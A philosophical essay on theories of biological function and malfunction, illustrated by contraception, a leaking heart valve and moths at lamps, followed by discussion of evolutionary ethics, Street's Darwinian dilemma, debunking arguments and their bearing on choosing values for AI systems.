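If a fifty-year-old woman's heart valve no longer closes, blood leaks back with each beat. Natural selection favored heart valves because they prevented this, and no change in her surroundings would make hers close. The selected-effects theory counts the valve as malfunctioning, and so does the statistical theory if most women her age have better valves. On the causal-role theory, the valve has lost its role in preventing leaks but may have gained one in diagnosis, because its murmur helps her doctor identify the problem.

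A moth circles a lamp until it is exhausted. One explanation is that flying insects keep their backs to the brightest part of their surroundings, which before artificial light was usually the sky. This kept them level, but near a lamp it tips them over and bends their path. If this is right, the steering would work with the lamp off, so on the selected-effects theory this is a mismatch. On the statistical theory, too, nothing is broken if the moth steers as well as other moths. If lamps became so common that steering by brightness typically did moths no good, the response would have lost its function on the statistical theory, and there would still be no malfunction.

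Contraception is a harder case because it involves several functions. The couple's sexual desire works as it always has, and by the argument above, so does their planning. But the combined pill works mainly by stopping the ovaries from releasing eggs, and releasing eggs is what ovaries are for. The hormones in the pill resemble those that prevent ovulation during pregnancy, when an ovary should not release an egg. Much like the moth at the lamp, the woman's ovaries are responding correctly to a misleading signal, though she introduced this one deliberately. They would release eggs again if she stopped taking the pill.

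The case of a woman on the contraceptive pill is less clear on Boorse's theory. He asks whether each part of the body is ready to do its job with typical efficiency. While she takes the pill, her ovaries are not ready to release an egg, which looks like a malfunction. If nearly all women her age took the pill, this would be typical and would no longer count as a malfunction, even though nothing in her had changed.

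Suppose instead that the man had a vasectomy. A surgeon has cut the ducts that carry his sperm, so they would not carry any even under Normal conditions. By the selected-effects test they malfunction, even though he chose to have the operation.

| Case | Selected effects | Causal role | Typical contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking heart valve | Malfunction | No malfunction possible | Malfunction, if most people of that age and sex have better valves |
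| Moth at a lamp | Mismatch | No malfunction possible | No malfunction, if it steers like other moths |
| Sexual desire with contraception | Mismatch | No malfunction possible | No malfunction, if the desire is typical |
| Ovaries on the pill | Able to perform, but in abNormal conditions | No malfunction possible | Arguably malfunction, while most women of that age ovulate |
| Sperm ducts after a vasectomy | Malfunction | No malfunction possible | Malfunction |

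So it is not quite true that contraception never involves a malfunction. What is true is that a malfunction need not be bad for anyone. Millikan and Garson both call functions "normative", but they use the word in a thinner sense than moral philosophers do, to mean only that a trait can fall short of its function. Millikan says explicitly that this is not an evaluation. The cut ducts fall short of a standard that the man has no wish for them to meet. (Some theories of disorder accordingly require harm as well as malfunction.)

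### Whether a person has a function

All these verdicts concern parts of people. Someone might try to extend them to the couple themselves:

1. Selection favoured human hearts, eyes and sexual desires because of their effects on reproduction.
2. So these traits have functions that serve reproduction.
3. So the function of a human being is to reproduce.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2, just as a bridge does not have the function of holding plates together merely because each of its rivets does.

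An opponent could argue more strongly by applying the theory to the whole person rather than to her parts. In Millikan's rough definition of 1989, a thing has the function F if it originated as a copy of earlier things that did F partly because of the properties it copied, and if it exists because they did F. The woman inherited much of her nature from ancestors who reproduced partly because of that nature, and she exists because they did. By this definition, reproducing seems to be her function.

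In *Biofunctions* Millikan notes that such a simple description also fits each stage of any cyclical process, and adds the requirement that things with the trait must have done better than competitors without it because of the effect in question. Heart valves meet this requirement, since tight valves stopped the backflow and so did better than leaky ones. It is hard to say what whole human beings were competing with. If they were competing with human beings who did not reproduce, then the claim is that those who reproduced left more offspring than those who didn't, which states the result of selection without naming any effect that explains it.

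Whole organisms could still have functions. Garson points out that selection can act at several levels, including that of the group. If honeybee colonies with diligent workers produced more new colonies than others did, feeding larvae could be the function of a worker bee as a whole. A similar argument about humans would need evidence that groups of humans competed and that a certain kind of person became common because of what such people did for their group. Even then, the function might not include having offspring, just as a worker bee's normally does not.

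The other theories do not help the opponent much. Boorse assigns functions to parts and processes, according to what they contribute to the organism. On the causal-role theory, a woman has the function of reproducing if we are explaining how the species persists. But she also has the function of feeding gut bacteria if we are explaining how those persist, and she cannot malfunction in either role.

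Finally, even if reproduction were the function of a human being, the couple would not be malfunctioning. They are fertile and could have children, just as an unused can opener in a drawer can still open cans. An infertile couple could not use this defence and would have to rely on the earlier point that the argument gives persons no such function.

### Davies's objection

Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that the selected-effects theory cannot allow for malfunction at all, which would remove one of the main reasons for accepting it. He distinguishes two types to which a trait can belong. In the peppered moths of industrial England, wing colour is the *generic trait type*, and dark wings, the variant that succeeded on sooty trees, are the *selected functional type*. As Sullivan-Bissett reconstructs the argument, applied here to heart valves, it runs:

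1. A type of valve has its function because earlier members had a certain property, the ability to close, and reproduced better as a result.
2. The type whose persistence this explains must be the same type that succeeded.
3. So only valves that can close belong to the functional type.
4. The leaking valve cannot close.
5. So it does not belong to the type, has no function of closing, and is not malfunctioning.

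If the theorist avoids this by assigning the function to the generic type, then pale wings in a sooty wood would have the function of hiding moths against dark bark, even though pale wings never hid them there.

Sullivan-Bissett first replies that the argument proves less than Davies claims. Even if a valve must have had the ability to close in order to join the type, nothing in the theory requires it to keep that ability. The fifty-year-old's valve worked for decades and then wore out, so it still belongs to the type but can no longer do its job. Davies says that a trait leaves the type when it loses the ability, but Sullivan-Bissett finds no argument for this.

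A heart that is defective from birth still counts as a heart, on the usual view, because a trait belongs to its type by descent. Millikan asked what makes a can opener that opens nothing a can opener, and denied that resemblance is enough, since driftwood that looks like an oar is not an oar. Descent alone is not enough either, because your lungs also come from ancestors who had hearts. Sullivan-Bissett therefore requires that a heart descend from hearts that selection favoured for pumping and that its physical structure fall within a certain range. That range could be specified by how far the genes' activity departed from what produced the ancestral hearts. Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, in which mutations in the gene TBX5 often leave a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The result is close enough to an ordinary heart to count as a defective one. If development produced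 only a lump of tissue, the lump would not be a heart and so could not malfunction as one. She admits that the boundary is vague.

Maarten Franssen, whom Sullivan-Bissett cites, offers a simpler reply that attacks premise 2. For selection to favour a kind of valve, its members need only do well on average. If a factory stays in business because its kettles usually boil water, a dud made there today also exists because of the kettles that worked. Similarly, the success of earlier valves explains why the lineage still exists, including members that never closed. This seems to answer the objection, although a theorist still needs something like Sullivan-Bissett's condition to distinguish members of the lineage from mere lumps of tissue.

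These replies do not address Davies's broader view that anyone who wants to explain nature scientifically should give up the idea of malfunction. A doctor could say that this valve leaks, that most do not, and that leaks shorten lives, without mentioning what valves are for. Sullivan-Bissett aims only to show that the selected-effects theory can allow for malfunction, not that everyone must believe in it.

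### Functions that come from learning

Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, extends the theory beyond natural selection to other processes that keep what works and discard what doesn't. He defines the function of a trait as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction *or differential retention* within a population. Neurons in an adult brain don't have offspring, but some connections between them outlast others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give those connections functions. On his account, trial-and-error learning also gives behaviors functions. If an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, it will keep the piercing cry, and the function of that cry is then to bring him.

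Suppose the woman used to keep her pills in her handbag and often forgot them. She tried leaving them by the bed, then beside her toothbrush, and the last habit stuck because she missed fewer pills. On Garson's theory, the toothbrush habit has the function of getting the pill taken, although none of her ancestors had pills or a toothbrush. That function sets the standard for whether the habit malfunctions. It malfunctions if a head injury destroys the habit, but not if she forgets a pill because her toothbrush is packed for a journey, since the habit is then intact and only its usual conditions are missing.

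Critics say Garson's theory assigns functions to too many things. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, so the hard rocks are "retained" because of their hardness, yet nobody thinks a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson replied that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. Neander then offered a counterexample, a pile of rocks that grind against each other. Garson answered that each member of a population must interact with many others, not only its neighbours. His critics then put the rocks in a tumbler, where they all collide. Garson concedes that requiring more interaction doesn't exclude this case and that his theory needs a substantive revision. He also points out that the older theory has the same problem, because clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural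 selection, yet a crystal that fails to split in two isn't malfunctioning.

Millikan's idea of *derived* functions offers a more conservative way to reach many of the same verdicts. She holds that the products of a mechanism can have functions that come from the function of the mechanism that made them. For example, young sea otters learn what to eat from their mothers. The learning mechanism has the function of making the pup eat whatever its mother eats, so if she eats sea urchins, the pup's new disposition has the derived function of getting it to eat sea urchins. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-effects theory needs derived functions, and that they already cover what learning produces.

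Millikan holds that a learned standard comes from an evolved mechanism, while Garson holds that the learning process can create it directly. Garson accepts that a learned function may then oppose an evolved one in the same part of the body. For example, the brain's reward system may have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex, and acquire the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both during a person's lifetime. Fagerberg objects to the theory because it allows such conflicts. Garson thinks they are a discovery, and notes that selection at different levels already produces conflicts on the traditional theory.

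Millikan's version also allows for conflict. She argues that a conscious intention has a function that coincides with its content. If so, the couple's intention to avoid pregnancy has the function of avoiding pregnancy, even on a theory that derives all functions from selection. When the woman forgets her pill and conceives, her ovaries have done what ovaries were selected to do, but her intention has failed to perform its function.

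Learned functions don't always express what a person wants. A slot machine's occasional wins can build a gambling habit, much as the toothbrush built the woman's. On Garson's theory, the habit's function is to produce the wins that kept it going. It may perform that function now and then for years, while the gambler loses his house and wishes he could stop.

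## Whether evolutionary origins give values authority or take it away

The gambler's habit may perform its function perfectly, and he still has every reason to break it. A function that comes from natural selection might seem to deserve more respect, because it belongs to human nature and not to one man's bad luck. Someone who thinks so could argue:

1. Sexual desire spread among the couple's ancestors because it led them to have children.
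2. So leading to children is a function of the couple's sexual desire.
3. People have a reason to let their traits perform their functions.
4. So the couple have a reason to have children.

On the selected-effects theory, step 2 follows from step 1. Step 3 does not follow from anything before it.

### From "selected for" to "ought to"

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Klenk's *Evolutionary Ethics* quotes the passage and offers one example of the mistake, the claim that contraception is wrong because it prevents the "natural" outcome of intercourse. Hume's point shows that step 3 needs its own support, not that it is false.

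There are also good grounds for rejecting step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a tendency to kill stepchildren is probably an adaptation in a number of species. If it were one in men too, step 3 would imply that every stepfather has a reason to kill his stepchild. But a stepfather who spares the child gives up nothing he had any reason to want. If he had a reason to kill her, he would be giving something up, as he gives up his evenings when he works late to pay for her shoes. This would be true even if, as a defender could say, the reason were weak and the child's life easily outweighed it.

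Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who championed Darwin, made a more general objection in an 1893 lecture, part of which appears as *Ethics Opposes the Biological Struggle for Existence*. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". If all our inclinations have the same kind of origin, we cannot use that origin to decide which to act on. Huxley also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misled people, because "fittest" suggests "best". If the climate cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

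Huxley then went too far by claiming that good conduct is in all respects opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence, and that society progresses ethically by combating nature. A mother who feeds her baby does what selection favoured, and she has no reason to combat that. The fact that a tendency evolved doesn't make it suspect, even if it gives the tendency no authority.

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) attacked attempts to close the gap between facts and values by defining "good". His target, as Klenk explains, was Herbert Spencer, who had identified "good" with "more evolved". If "good" meant "favoured by selection", anyone who understood the words would know that whatever selection favours is good, just as they know that a bachelor is unmarried. But someone can know that selection favoured large families and still sensibly ask whether large families are good.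 Because that question is open, the two expressions do not mean the same thing.

Moore's open-question argument rules out a definition of goodness but not a discovery about what goodness is. Before modern chemistry, people who understood the word "water" could sensibly have asked whether water was H2O, even though it is. Anyone who claims such a discovery about goodness needs evidence, as the chemists did, and the stepfather example is evidence against this one.

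### Goodness from the life-form

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson tried to find norms in nature without equating goodness with reproductive success. They began with descriptions of how a kind of living thing lives, such as "oaks have deep roots" or "hawks have keen sight". "Oaks have deep roots" could still be true if most of this year's oaks had shallow ones, and the shallow-rooted trees would be defective as oaks. Foot thought that we judge a person's will in the same way, and that vices are natural defects. Human beings depend on one another's promises, so someone who makes promises without meaning to keep them lacks something that humans need, as the shallow-rooted oak lacks something that oaks need.

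Foot regarded the inability to reproduce as a defect, but not the choice to remain childless, because she thought the human good differs from the good of plants and animals.

William FitzPatrick objects that the ends biologists find in living things are not, in general, ends of flourishing. He summarises his argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. Biologists, he argues, need some version of the selected-effects theory to say what a trait is for, but selection favours what promotes an organism's welfare only when this also helps to spread its genes.

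Behaviours that selection favoured can be vicious by human standards. A male lion often kills cubs that are not his, and their mother soon becomes ready to mate with him. If selection favoured this, a male too gentle to do it is defective. Had human males evolved the same disposition, a kind stepfather would have a natural defect, and on Foot's theory his kindness would seem to be a vice. Odenbaugh (2017), in *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?*, likewise argues that combining natural goodness with selected-effects functions leads to implausible moral judgements, and that appealing to cultural instead of genetic evolution does not help.

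Foot's defenders reply that she was not doing evolutionary biology. *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?* answers FitzPatrick by arguing that an evolutionary view of living things cannot replace judgements about life-forms. In a book review, Settegast says Foot's early critics misread her claims as scientific biology. Parisa Moosavi takes another route, which FitzPatrick mentions. She adopts a theory of function based on how organisms are organised, and on this theory functions do serve flourishing. She leaves the details of human flourishing to inquiry outside biology.

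These replies may save Foot's theory, but only if it no longer draws any support from evolutionary origins. If a kind stepfather is a good human being regardless of what selection favoured, facts about selection do not make him good. To find out whether the couple are living well, one would have to ask about their friendships, their work and whether they feel anything is missing.

### Dearnaley on the origin of "ought"

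Dearnaley's *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* (2024), part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, traces the origin of "ought" to biology. Goals are absent from chemistry but common in psychology, so they must have appeared somewhere in between. Selection produces organisms whose behaviour steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others, which amounts to a preference ordering over states of the world. Humans evolved in groups of around 50 to 100 whose members gained a lot by exchanging help, and they came to care about fair treatment and to turn on anyone they caught being unfair. Dearnaley thinks something like a simple social contract can evolve this way without anyone drafting it.

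Dearnaley concedes that his account has lost, or at least not explained, the sense in which "ought" carries normative authority. He defines an optimal strategy as one that wins in terms of fitness, and he grants that a critic who thinks authority is essential to Hume's argument could correctly say that he is still describing what is. He leaves that question aside because he considers himself unqualified to answer it and thinks it is irrelevant to AI alignment. He keeps the engineer's "ought". When engineers say they ought to use a certain beam in a bridge, they mean that the bridge might otherwise fall down.

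The engineer's "ought" is legitimate, but it depends on somebody wanting the bridge to stand. In the same sense, the couple ought to use the pill, because they want to avoid pregnancy, and ought to have a baby only if they want descendants. Dearnaley writes that an evolved agent's purpose is to maximise its fitness, as far as it locally can, but this can only be shorthand for what selection favoured. That leaves evolution as a plausible explanation of why creatures that want things exist and why they so often want fairness and safe children, and such an explanation helps to predict what people will want.

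Whether values have authority seems relevant to alignment. People want to be fair, and they also want advantages for their own group. A designer who knew exactly how both desires had evolved would still have to decide which one a machine should serve when they conflict. The engineer's "ought" cannot settle this, because it applies only once a goal has been chosen.

### When an origin undermines a belief

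Other philosophers use the same evolutionary facts for the opposite purpose. A *debunking argument* holds that a value's origin removes the justification for holding it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) introduces the idea with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You have lost your justification, because the pill would have worked whether or not the belief was true. Epistemologists call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. It isn't evidence against the belief, which could still be true by coincidence. (One species of baobab is in fact native to Australia.) You could regain the justification by looking baobabs up in a reliable botany book.

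Applied to values, the argument has two premises. The causal premise is that natural selection shaped a certain value. The epistemic premise is that it did so regardless of whether the value was correct. The causal premise is not enough by itself to discredit the value, since selection also shaped human eyesight, which we trust partly because seeing a leopard helped our ancestors only when there was a leopard.

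Joyce's own argument concerns morality as a whole. He thinks evolution, together with ordinary psychology and sociology, can completely explain why people have concepts such as guilt and fairness and why they hold moral beliefs, without assuming that any of those beliefs is true. Moral truths would then be like witches, whose existence isn't needed to explain why people once believed in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this explanation is complete only if nobody has ever reached a moral belief by grasping good reasons for it. Someone who thinks human trafficking is wrong because of the suffering it causes will say that many people have done so. Joyce would have to show that this person is mistaken before using his premise against them.

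### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) argues against *realism*, the view that some things are valuable, or are reasons for action, independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. She wants to keep most of our values but reject the realist's account of what makes them true.

Street begins with how closely common values match what selection would favour. People across cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that a kindness deserves one in return. We can imagine creatures with the opposite values, but they would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees, too, seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food. On Street's account, people inherit cruder tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than moral beliefs. Selection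 shaped these tendencies, which influenced the judgements people made once they could reflect and speak. She admits that this evolutionary story is speculative, and argues for what would follow if it is roughly right.

The dilemma can be set out as follows:

1. Selection has strongly influenced what people value.
2. If realism is true, selection either tended to push people towards the independent truths about value or had no relation to them.
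3. If it had no relation to them, most of our values are probably mistaken, barring an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If it did push people towards them, this was because grasping them helped our ancestors to reproduce.
5. That is a poor scientific explanation of why people have the values they do.
6. So realists must accept either widespread error or bad science.

Street illustrates premise 3 with a boat that sets out for Bermuda and goes wherever the wind and tides take it. It might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could answer that people steer by reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street replies that reflection always tests some values against others. If selection has contaminated all of them, the values people use to test the others are contaminated too.

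Premise 5 rests on a comparison between two explanations of why people came to make value judgements, such as the judgement that one should return favours. According to the *tracking account*, people who made this judgement did well because it was true and knowing it was useful. According to the *adaptive link account*, they did well because the judgement led them to return favours, which brought further help. The adaptive link account assumes less, since it works whether or not the judgement is true. It is also clearer, because nobody has explained how failing to notice an independent truth about value would harm a creature, whereas a creature that fails to notice a fire may burn to death. Finally, it explains cases that the tracking account cannot, such as the deep human tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist who thinks this treatment unjustified can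 hardly say that the tendency evolved because people recognised a truth about value.

Some philosophers still defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. Others seek a form of realism that does not need it. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's theory of reasons avoids Street's version of the dilemma in this way but faces a different version.

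A more common reply is that selection may not have shaped all our moral beliefs. Humans can understand quantum field theory, although understanding it never helped our ancestors reproduce. They may likewise have learned to recognise moral reasons through general abilities that evolved for other purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some people think we should stop having children altogether, a belief that is hard to attribute to evolutionary bias. It also argues that Street's remark about contaminated tools assumes what she needs to prove, that the contamination is everywhere. That seems right, but the comparison with physics helps realists less than it first appears, because physicists can check their reasoning against experiments, while moral reasoning has to rely on other moral judgements.

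*Third-factor accounts* accept that evolution influenced our values but deny that it would be a coincidence if those values were correct. Two watches can agree without affecting each other if their owners set them by the same radio signal. David Enoch suggests that survival and reproduction could play the role of that signal. If they are good, and selection favoured values that promote them, then those values will tend to be correct even though our ancestors were not detecting goodness. But this requires some way of knowing that survival and reproduction are good. If we believe they are because they seem good to us, we are relying on the kind of judgement that Street has called into doubt.

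Street responds similarly to David Copp, who thinks moral truths concern what societies need to survive and cooperate. She says an evolved mind would naturally find his theory attractive. It would be different if God revealed the moral truths independently, because we could then compare our values with them.

But this standard may be too strict. If nobody may use an evolved judgement to defend evolved judgements, other beliefs will be hard to defend too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout, describes the best-known form of this overgeneralisation objection. People judge what there is reason to believe as well as what there is reason to do, and selection presumably shaped both kinds of judgement. So if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Whether fossils are a reason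 to believe in dinosaurs would then depend on our attitudes, which many philosophers find absurd. The objection does not identify a mistake in Street's argument, and she could accept the result. But it makes her conclusion much harder to accept, especially since a debunker needs us to agree that we have reason to give up beliefs like the one about baobabs.

Street's own answer is *constructivism*. On the version she describes, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she has that reason in reflective equilibrium, that is, after adjusting her views until they fitted together. This removes the coincidence, because selection influenced people's attitudes and those attitudes determine what they have reason to do. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. People's attitudes settle the facts about table manners, so nobody needs a special explanation of why their beliefs match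 those facts. People can still be wrong about their reasons. If the woman felt for a week that she ought to have a baby to please her mother, but would reject this on reflection, constructivism implies that she never had that reason.

A drawback of constructivism is that creatures with a different history could have very different reasons. Darwin wrote in 1871 that if humans grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that truly rational bees would ask whether they had good reason to do what evolution disposed them to do. They might ask this and stop killing, but if they still believed in the duty after reflecting on it, a constructivist would have to say that they had a reason to kill.

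All these arguments concern values that could be mistaken about something, but many preferences can't be mistaken in that way. Suppose the couple enjoy sailing, and they learn that a taste for exploring spread because it led their ancestors to food. This doesn't show that they were wrong about any fact about sailing, and they can go on enjoying it as they did before they knew why.

### Debunking some values and keeping others

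Street and Joyce offer *global* debunking arguments, which target a whole domain of value. *Local* arguments target particular values. For example, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that natural selection explains away our partiality towards ourselves and our families, but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally, which they think people reach by reason. François Jaquet argues that our tendency to rank humans above other animals comes from tribalism and is therefore unjustified.

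Local arguments look safer because they leave other values intact, which can be used to correct the faulty ones. But they are also easy to turn against the values they are meant to spare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rival explanation of Singer's principle. Early humans lived mostly in small groups and had few chances to waste kindness on outsiders, so selection could have favoured a fairly indiscriminate sympathy. Concern for distant strangers would then be a misfiring of that sympathy, extended by people who like to be consistent. If the mere availability of such an explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits impartiality. A debunker therefore needs evidence that the explanation is true and that it leaves no room for good reasons to hold the value.

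Changing the details of a moral dilemma can sometimes show whether an evolved reaction explains people's judgments about it. Most people think it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others, but permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Joshua Greene attributes the difference to an evolved alarm at violence that is "up close and personal", and thinks this undermines moral rules against using one person to save several. If people still object when a switch drops the man from the bridge, so that nobody has to touch him, alarm at close-up violence cannot be the whole explanation.

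### Debunking and the choice of values for AI

Dale and Saad apply these arguments to the question of which values an AI system should act on. They start with the most ambitious version, which holds that our values are products of evolution and are therefore deeply, universally and irremediably mistaken. If that were right, nobody could choose values for an AI with any confidence. Telling the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true would not help, because that decision would rest on another of our value judgements.

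They consider global arguments the clearest threat of this kind but also, arguably, the least plausible. When an argument would overturn a large share of what we believe, it can be more reasonable to reject the argument than to revise all those beliefs. Local arguments are more plausible and can still cause trouble. If one undermined the belief that humans matter more than other beings, designers would have no settled view of how to weigh human interests against those of AI systems, and they might need one.

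Basing an AI's values on human preferences would not avoid the problem of evolutionary debunking, because people might want an AI to consider the best available evidence, including evidence about where their preferences came from. Debunking could also affect whose preferences count. If designers ignored the preferences of digital minds only because human sympathies evolved among other humans, a local debunking argument might undermine the exclusion. Constructivism does not offer complete protection either. In Dale and Saad's example, a person believes that wasting food is always wrong, but certain facts about evolution would lead her to drop the belief if she reflected with full information. On a constructivist view, evidence for those facts is evidence that her belief is false.

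A successful debunking argument usually makes people less sure of a value without making them certain that it is wrong. How designers should respond depends on how people ought to act under moral uncertainty. Suppose they are 60% confident in a theory that gives humans priority and 40% confident in one that counts all sentient beings equally, and a debunking argument lowers the 60% to 52%. Under a rule called My Favorite Theory, they should follow the theory they find most credible, so nothing changes. Another approach is to weigh each theory's verdict by its probability. If a policy is worth 10 on the first theory and −12 on the second, its expected value falls from 1.2 to −0.56, and the designers should abandon it. However, this approach requires a common scale for the two theories, and nobody knows how to construct one.

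An AI that reasons well might also come across debunking arguments by itself. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the relevant information, since the premises are scattered through any large body of text. Training an AI to accept only good debunking arguments is risky too. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against animals as a product of tribalism might then reject the importance of friends and family.

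Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that persuaded one member to do something terrible would probably not persuade the rest. An AI that is slow to change its values might keep a mistaken one, so they also want human overseers to be able to correct it later.

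### Two values with similar origins

Parents favour their own children, and people favour their own group. Selection probably played a large part in both tendencies. If an evolutionary origin were enough to justify or discredit a value, it would do the same to both of these.

Learning that a value evolved can undermine some values and leave others intact. A mother who reads about kin selection still has the reasons she always had for caring about her son, who needs looking after and would suffer if she stopped. A man who has always felt that foreigners matter less may find, once he learns why he feels this, that he has nothing else to say in its favour. He is like someone who learns that his belief about baobabs came from a pill and has no botany book to check it against. An evolutionary origin alone therefore neither justifies nor discredits a value. It can discredit a value that is held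 to be correct if the value's cause had no connection with its being correct and nothing else supports it.

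## Evolutionary failure and human failure compared

If an evolutionary origin neither justifies nor discredits a value, a person can do badly by evolution's standard and well by their own, or the other way round. Evolutionary failure means having low fitness or a trait that does not perform its selected function. Human failure means falling short of what the person wants, values or would endorse on reflection. The rows of the table below use fitness as the evolutionary standard.

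| | Success by the person's own standard | Failure by the person's own standard |
|---|---|---|
| High fitness | A couple wanted three children and are raising them well | A violently jealous man has four children with a wife who is afraid to leave him, and he hates what he does |
| Low fitness | A couple wanted no children, use contraception and are content | A woman wants children but has blocked fallopian tubes |

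The parents of three do well by both evolutionary and human standards, even though the standards differ. If a fourth child would survive and take little from the others, selection favours having one, but the parents are tired and like their family as it is, so they have no reason to.

The infertile woman fails by both standards, but the two failures have different remedies. If she wanted a child to bring up, adopting one would give her that without changing her fitness. If a clinic instead removed some of her eggs during an operation and secretly gave them to another couple, who had twins, her fitness would rise by two children, but she would still have no child to bring up.

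The jealous man's violence has kept other men away and his wife at home, so he has left more descendants than most. He fails by his own standard because he loves her and is ashamed. If he approved of his violence, he would no longer fail by that standard, but he would still be wronging his wife. Morality therefore includes other people's standards as well as a person's own.

If the rows were based on selected functions instead of fitness, the childless couple would move up, because the pill has not broken anything in their bodies. The infertile woman would stay in the same row, because her fallopian tubes cannot carry an egg under any conditions.

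### Genes and vehicles

The psychologist Keith Stanovich built a theory of rationality on this division in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He started from Richard Dawkins's argument in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that genes, not individuals or groups, benefit from natural selection. Dawkins described bodies as vehicles, or robots, that genes build and outlast. According to Prospect's *What drives the human*, Stanovich calls behaviour evolutionarily rational if it serves the interests of the genes and instrumentally rational if it fulfils the goals of the vehicle. The two often coincide because a vehicle usually has to stay alive to serve its genes.

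The "interests" of genes, like evolution's goals, are shorthand. Stanovich distinguishes an action's effect on gene frequencies from its effect on the person's goals.

Stanovich explains how evolutionary failure and human failure can differ by asking how tightly evolution controls behaviour. It controls blinking tightly, so the lid closes when something approaches the eye, but it leaves planning much freer. Similarly, engineers cannot steer a vehicle on Mars from moment to moment, because radio signals take minutes to arrive, so they have to let it make some decisions itself. A vehicle with that much freedom can end up serving purposes its builders never had. In Stanovich's terms, people are the vehicles, and they put their own goals first by letting deliberate reasoning override automatic responses when the two conflict.

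A jealous man may want to be rid of his jealousy because he loves his wife, but the capacity for love very probably evolved too. His conflict is between two inherited tendencies, and one of them counts as his own goal because he endorses it after thinking about both. The word "rebellion" is misleading here because it suggests that he has a standpoint independent of his inherited desires.

### Changing what evolution built

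Suppose someone offers this man a drug that dulls jealousy. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for such interventions, the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? An intervention passes only if there is an answer, and they describe three kinds.

Bostrom and Sandberg describe *value discordance*, in which selection favoured something other than what we care about. One of their examples is contraception. An engineer whose only aim was reproduction would not regard the lack of a convenient way to switch off fertility as a defect, but people who want to plan their families do. Bostrom and Sandberg also list sexual jealousy, status envy, anxiety and boredom among the emotions that may have been essential to reproduction in the past and still make people suffer.

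If selection kept jealousy, reducing it should lower fitness in some way, and the man should be able to say how, not just that evolution had other priorities. His wife might be more likely to leave him, for example, or he might unknowingly raise another man's child. If he can live with those risks, he has one less reason to expect the drug to backfire. If he cannot think of any effect that would lower fitness, he should worry that the drug does something nobody has noticed. The test does not show that the drug is safe, since it could still damage his liver.

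A second kind of answer is that circumstances have changed, and a compromise that used to work well no longer does. The third is that selection could not reach a better design, as in Bostrom and Sandberg's example of the appendix. Having no appendix would probably have increased our ancestors' fitness, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection could not remove it gradually. Someone with appendicitis fails by both standards, and so does someone with sickle-cell anaemia. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause the anaemia. Selection keeps the gene common where malaria is common, even though each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies.

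### Sugar

Bostrom and Sandberg treat the human sweet tooth as a case of changed circumstances rather than value discordance. Where food is scarce and the supply unreliable, craving high-calorie food and storing the surplus as fat is useful. In rich countries today, they write, the risks of obesity and diabetes outweigh the risk of under-nutrition, and many people's natural levels of appetite and body fat are too high for their health.

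Consider a man of thirty who drinks two litres of cola a day. Over the years he gains weight, and his tissues respond less and less to insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into cells. His pancreas makes up for this by producing more, until it no longer can. His blood sugar then stays high and begins to damage his blood vessels, nerves and eyes. (Sugar is only one cause of type 2 diabetes. Total calories, inactivity and inherited risk all contribute.)

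His craving for sugar and his body's readiness to store fat are healthy mechanisms in the wrong environment, so they are cases of mismatch and not malfunction. But by the end they have helped to cause a malfunction in his pancreas, which cannot produce the insulin he needs.

He also fails by his own standard, assuming he wants to keep his sight and see his children grow up more than he wants the cola. How badly he fails by evolution's standard depends on his age when he develops diabetes. Diabetes at thirty can make it harder to father a child, and an early death leaves any children he has without his help. If he had developed the disease at seventy, it would have made almost no difference to his fitness, though it could still have blinded him.

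Sexual desire in a couple who use contraception is a mismatch too, but it isn't a problem for them. So we can't tell whether something is bad for anyone just from knowing that it is a mismatch. Knowing this does help a doctor decide where to look for a remedy, since there is no point, for example, in repairing a sense of taste that works.

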